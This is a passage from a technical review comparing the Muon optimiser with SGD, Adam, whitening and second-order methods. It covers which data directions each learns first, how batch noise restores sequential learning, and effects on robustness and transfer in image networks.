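The result reversed when they made the pixel brighter. Above an intensity of about 3.5, SGD's peak was lower than the other two, while Muon's barely changed. The original intensity was 1, so raising it to 3.5 multiplies the pixel's variance by about 12. Dragutinović and Ranganath conclude that SGD first learns whichever feature is dominant, whereas Muon learns both at similar speeds. The linear theory would predict this reversal, but they did not measure singular directions in the CNN, so the connection is an analogy.

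### Whitening the images

Whitening equalises the directions in the data rather than in the update. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues proved in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (2020) that whitening can make generalisation impossible in networks whose fully connected first layer starts from random weights with no preferred direction.

Let X be the matrix with one image per column, and let K = XᵀX, which holds the inner product of every pair of images. The network's first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating all the images together would not change its behaviour on average. Gradient descent preserves this property, so the predictions can depend only on K and the training labels.

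Suppose the training and test images together number no more than the pixel values in each image. If the whitening uses all of these images, K becomes the identity matrix, so every image is at right angles to every other. A test image of a cat is then no closer to the training cats than to the trucks, and accuracy can't be better than chance. If the whitening uses only the training images, the network can still interpolate between them, but it generalises less well.

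The theory predicts that whitening does little harm when there are many more images than dimensions. Wadia and colleagues still found a gap of about 20 percentage points between MLPs trained on whitened and unwhitened CIFAR-10, with roughly ten times as many training images as dimensions. By their formulas, describing the usable information at that size takes only about 5 per cent fewer numbers for whitened data. The size of the gap therefore probably depends more on which directions the network learns first than on how much information is lost.

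In the experiments, whitening sped up training. MLPs trained on whitened images reached a fixed training accuracy in up to 100 times fewer epochs. Whitening also hurt a wide residual network, a type of CNN that the theorem doesn't cover, although the network's accuracy began to recover at smaller dataset sizes.

The theorem applies to whitening and some second-order optimisers, but Muon does not have the same problem. The first layer's gradient is G = ΔXᵀ, where the columns of Δ are the backpropagated errors. Without momentum, Muon's update is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)G, and GGᵀ = ΔKΔᵀ, where K = XᵀX. The update still depends on K, whose eigenvalues are unchanged, so Muon changes how the network uses the differences in variance between images without erasing them from the data.

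### Equalising only the strong directions

Wadia and colleagues also found a setting where partial equalisation helped. They trained a small CNN on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images with a second-order method that multiplies the gradient by

((1 − λ)B + λI)⁻¹

where B is the Gauss–Newton approximation of the curvature and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is gradient descent, and at λ = 0 it equalises all directions with nonzero curvature. Near λ = 0.5, the test loss was lower than with gradient descent, and the network reached its best validation loss in fewer steps.

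At λ = 0.5, directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 learn at relative speeds of 1.98, 1 and 0.02, compared with 100, 1 and 0.01 under gradient descent. The method removes most of the gap between the strong and middle directions but still learns the weakest ones slowly. This slowness suits data whose weakest directions are mostly noise.

*HTMuon* (Pang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about Muon. Its method works like Muon^p with a power of 0.125, which turns singular values of 8, 1 and 0.1 into 1.30, 1 and 0.75. The weak directions therefore get slightly shorter steps than under exact Muon.

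| Network and data | SGD with momentum | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.15% | 95.39% | 95.63% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.16% | 95.97% | 96.13% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.82% | 77.95% | 78.24% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.57% | 79.85% | 80.16% |

The gains over Muon are consistent but small. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gain is 24 more correct classifications out of 10,000 test images, which a different random seed could also produce. In language models, Pang and colleagues found that Muon's usual approximation beat an exact SVD, and they suggest that the approximation helps by giving noisy directions less weight. But Shumaylov and colleagues found that an update that gave weak directions longer steps than strong ones matched Muon. The amount of noise in the weak directions probably differs between tasks and between early and late training.

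### How small batches restore the order

The theory that all directions learn at one speed assumes that each step uses the whole training set. But Jacobs and Burkholz argue that with small batches, Muon learns strong modes first.

Suppose a mode's missing strength is λ − θ. The gradient from a small batch adds a random error to this gap, and Muon keeps only the sign of the sum. If the error is much smaller than the gap, the mode takes a full step in the right direction almost every time. If the error is much larger, the sign is right only slightly more than half the time, and most of the steps cancel out.

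For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the average step is erf((λ − θ)/(s√2)). The error function erf is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. The average steps for three gaps are:

| Noise s | Gap of 4 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In the bottom row, the steps are almost proportional to the gaps, as they are under gradient descent. Batch noise tends to shrink as a network fits its data, so Jacobs and Burkholz set its variance to σ²ℒ, where ℒ is the loss and σ a constant. For a two-layer linear network, a mode then follows

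dθ/dτ = √θ erf((λ − θ) / √(2σ²ℒ))

When σ is large, replacing erf by its straight-line part and rescaling time gives

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

Gradient descent has θ in place of √θ. With L layers, the √θ factor becomes θ^(1−1/L), which approaches θ as L grows. Solving these equations for modes that start at 0.001 gives the following times to reach half the target. The units of time differ between rows, so only the order and the ratios are comparable.

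| Method | λ = 4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | Slowest ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon without noise, 2 layers | 2.77 | 1.35 | 0.64 | 4.3 |
| Muon with strong noise, 2 layers | 0.87 | 1.70 | 3.27 | 3.8 |
| Muon with strong noise, 4 layers | 1.18 | 3.13 | 8.03 | 6.8 |
| Gradient descent, 2 layers | 2.07 | 6.91 | 22.1 | 10.6 |

With noise, strong modes learn first again, but two-layer networks don't show the long delays seen with gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz note this about their simulated curves, and suggest that the delays may be missing because their noise model leaves out the low-rank structure of real batch noise.

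The argument also works for heavy-tailed noise like that in CifarNet, even when the variance is infinite, because a huge error can flip a sign but can't lengthen the step.

Jacobs and Burkholz tested the prediction by training a two-layer linear network to match a 10 × 10 matrix of rank five. Full-batch Muon learned the five modes in parallel, while Muon with one example per step learned them one after another, with or without momentum. In general, momentum should weaken this sequential learning, because it averages out noise before Muon takes the sign. Momentum of 0.9 reduces the variance of independent noise about 19-fold.

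In another test, the noise changed the final solution. The network had 100 inputs but only 40 training examples, and only five inputs mattered. Each weight was a product of 20 factors, and the optimiser used only the sign of each gradient entry, as Muon does for diagonal matrices. Full-batch training fitted the examples with many wrong nonzero weights. Training with one example per step recovered the five correct weights, and so did full-batch training with added noise. With two factors instead of 20, noise helped, but training did not fully recover the correct weights.

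Small batches don't always restore the order. Spectral GD still memorised the combinations when the network with seven kinds of input and output trained on 14 of the 56 possible examples per step. Using a quarter of the data per step may add too little noise to restore the order.

### Batch size and rank in vision transformers

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained DeiT, a vision transformer, with Muon at different batch sizes. On ImageNet, they used batches of 256 to 6,144 images and three step sizes. Larger batches gave weight matrices with a higher effective rank at every step size and tended to lower the validation accuracy. The effective rank of the matrix that determines how image patches attend to one another rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest to the largest batch. The trends were similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

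The results fit the theory, but they could also be explained by the number of training steps. All the CIFAR networks trained for 300 epochs, so a batch of 128 allowed about 117,000 steps and a batch of 16,384 only about 900. The step sizes came from the same three values, so the large-batch networks had far less opportunity to move away from their random starting weights, which have a high effective rank. Without a comparison with SGD, it is also unclear whether the trend is specific to Muon.

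A language-model experiment partly controls for this by raising the step size in proportion to the batch. Quadrupling the batch then increased the total effective rank by 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent at a fixed step size, and accuracy stayed the same. These differences are very small, though larger than the variation between seeds. The evidence for the noise mechanism is therefore strong in linear networks but only suggestive in transformers, where nobody has tracked the order in which the modes grow.

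### Robustness and transfer

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that Muon's features did better than Adam's on new kinds of images. This suggests that Muon's faster learning of weak directions doesn't mainly add noise. They trained a ResNet-18 and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million weights, on ImageNet, tuning the step size separately for each optimiser and averaging results over three seeds.

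To measure robustness, they tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. To measure transfer, they froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its features for four other datasets. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Optimiser | Corrupted images | Satellite images | Flowers | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 28.5 | 94.5 | 82.8 | 66.7 | 49.2 |
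| ResNet-18 | SGD | 31.9 | 94.7 | 84.8 | 68.7 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 32.2 | 94.9 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 53.0 |
| ViT-S | Adam | 54.1 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 71.6 | 44.8 |
| ViT-S | SGD | 49.2 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 69.2 | 40.4 |
| ViT-S | Muon | 55.8 | 95.8 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 46.4 |

Muon has the highest average in every column. In the ResNet-18, its lead over SGD on corrupted images is only 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between seeds, and SGD is slightly ahead on blurred and digitally distorted images. The lead over SGD is much larger in ViT-S, but SGD generally trains transformers poorly. The corruption scores are also plain accuracies, so a network that is more accurate on clean images would tend to score higher even if corruption lowered its accuracy just as much.

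Ruan and colleagues link Muon's better transfer to a higher effective rank of the features, which they compute from squared singular values. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, the effective rank was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. But a higher effective rank is not enough to explain Muon's lead. SGD did worse than Adam on three of the four datasets and on corrupted images, despite its higher rank. Values this low also suggest that one direction dominates the features, and that direction may be little more than their average.

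Their theory gives a clearer reason. Each class belongs to a group, such as dogs, and its features have a part of strength a shared by the whole group and a part of strength b unique to the class. A linear classifier learns to separate the groups and the classes within each group. With a = b and eight classes per group, gradient descent at first separates groups nine times as fast as classes. Adam separates groups nine times as fast throughout. Muon separates them only three times as fast, because it moves the weights equally fast along both kinds of direction but the features are still three times as strong along the group direction.

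At the same training loss, the network trained with Muon therefore separates similar classes by a wider margin than the one trained with Adam. Its margin is also wider than gradient descent's until the loss becomes extremely small. In this model, the weak directions contain useful distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and no noise. The transfer tests on flowers and cars require similarly fine distinctions.

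### Which data favour unequal speeds

The experiments agree better when sorted by what the strong and weak directions contain. For the image rows, this sorting is based on how the researchers built the data, not on measured singular directions.

| Data | Strong directions | Weak directions | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of input and output | The rule they share | Separate solutions for each combination | SGD |
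| MNIST with a faint extra pixel | Digit shapes | The pixel | SGD |
| MNIST with a bright extra pixel | The pixel | Digit shapes | Muon |
| Coloured MNIST | Colour | Digit shapes | Muon |
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes | Common classes | Rare classes | Muon, early in training |

The imbalance helps when the strong directions hold information that stays valid at test time and the weak ones hold noise or shortcuts. It hurts when the shortcut is strong, as with the digits joined to photographs, because the dominant feature can then leave little gradient for the useful one. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a benefit from whitening in a related setting, linear classifiers trained on a network's fixed features.

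Ordinary CIFAR-10 images don't fit neatly into either group. Hacohen and Weinshall found that the true classes correlate with the top components of natural images, which should favour learning those components first, and whitening the images does lower accuracy. Yet Zhang and Lin's tuned CifarNet was 1.5 points more accurate with Muon than with SGD. This may be because the weaker directions also help separate similar classes, such as cats and dogs, or because batch noise already makes Muon learn the strongest modes first. Training with Muon at several batch sizes, with the same number of steps and a step size tuned for each, would help distinguish these explanations. If noise keeps Muon from fitting useless directions, its test accuracy should fall as the batches grow, even at the same training loss.
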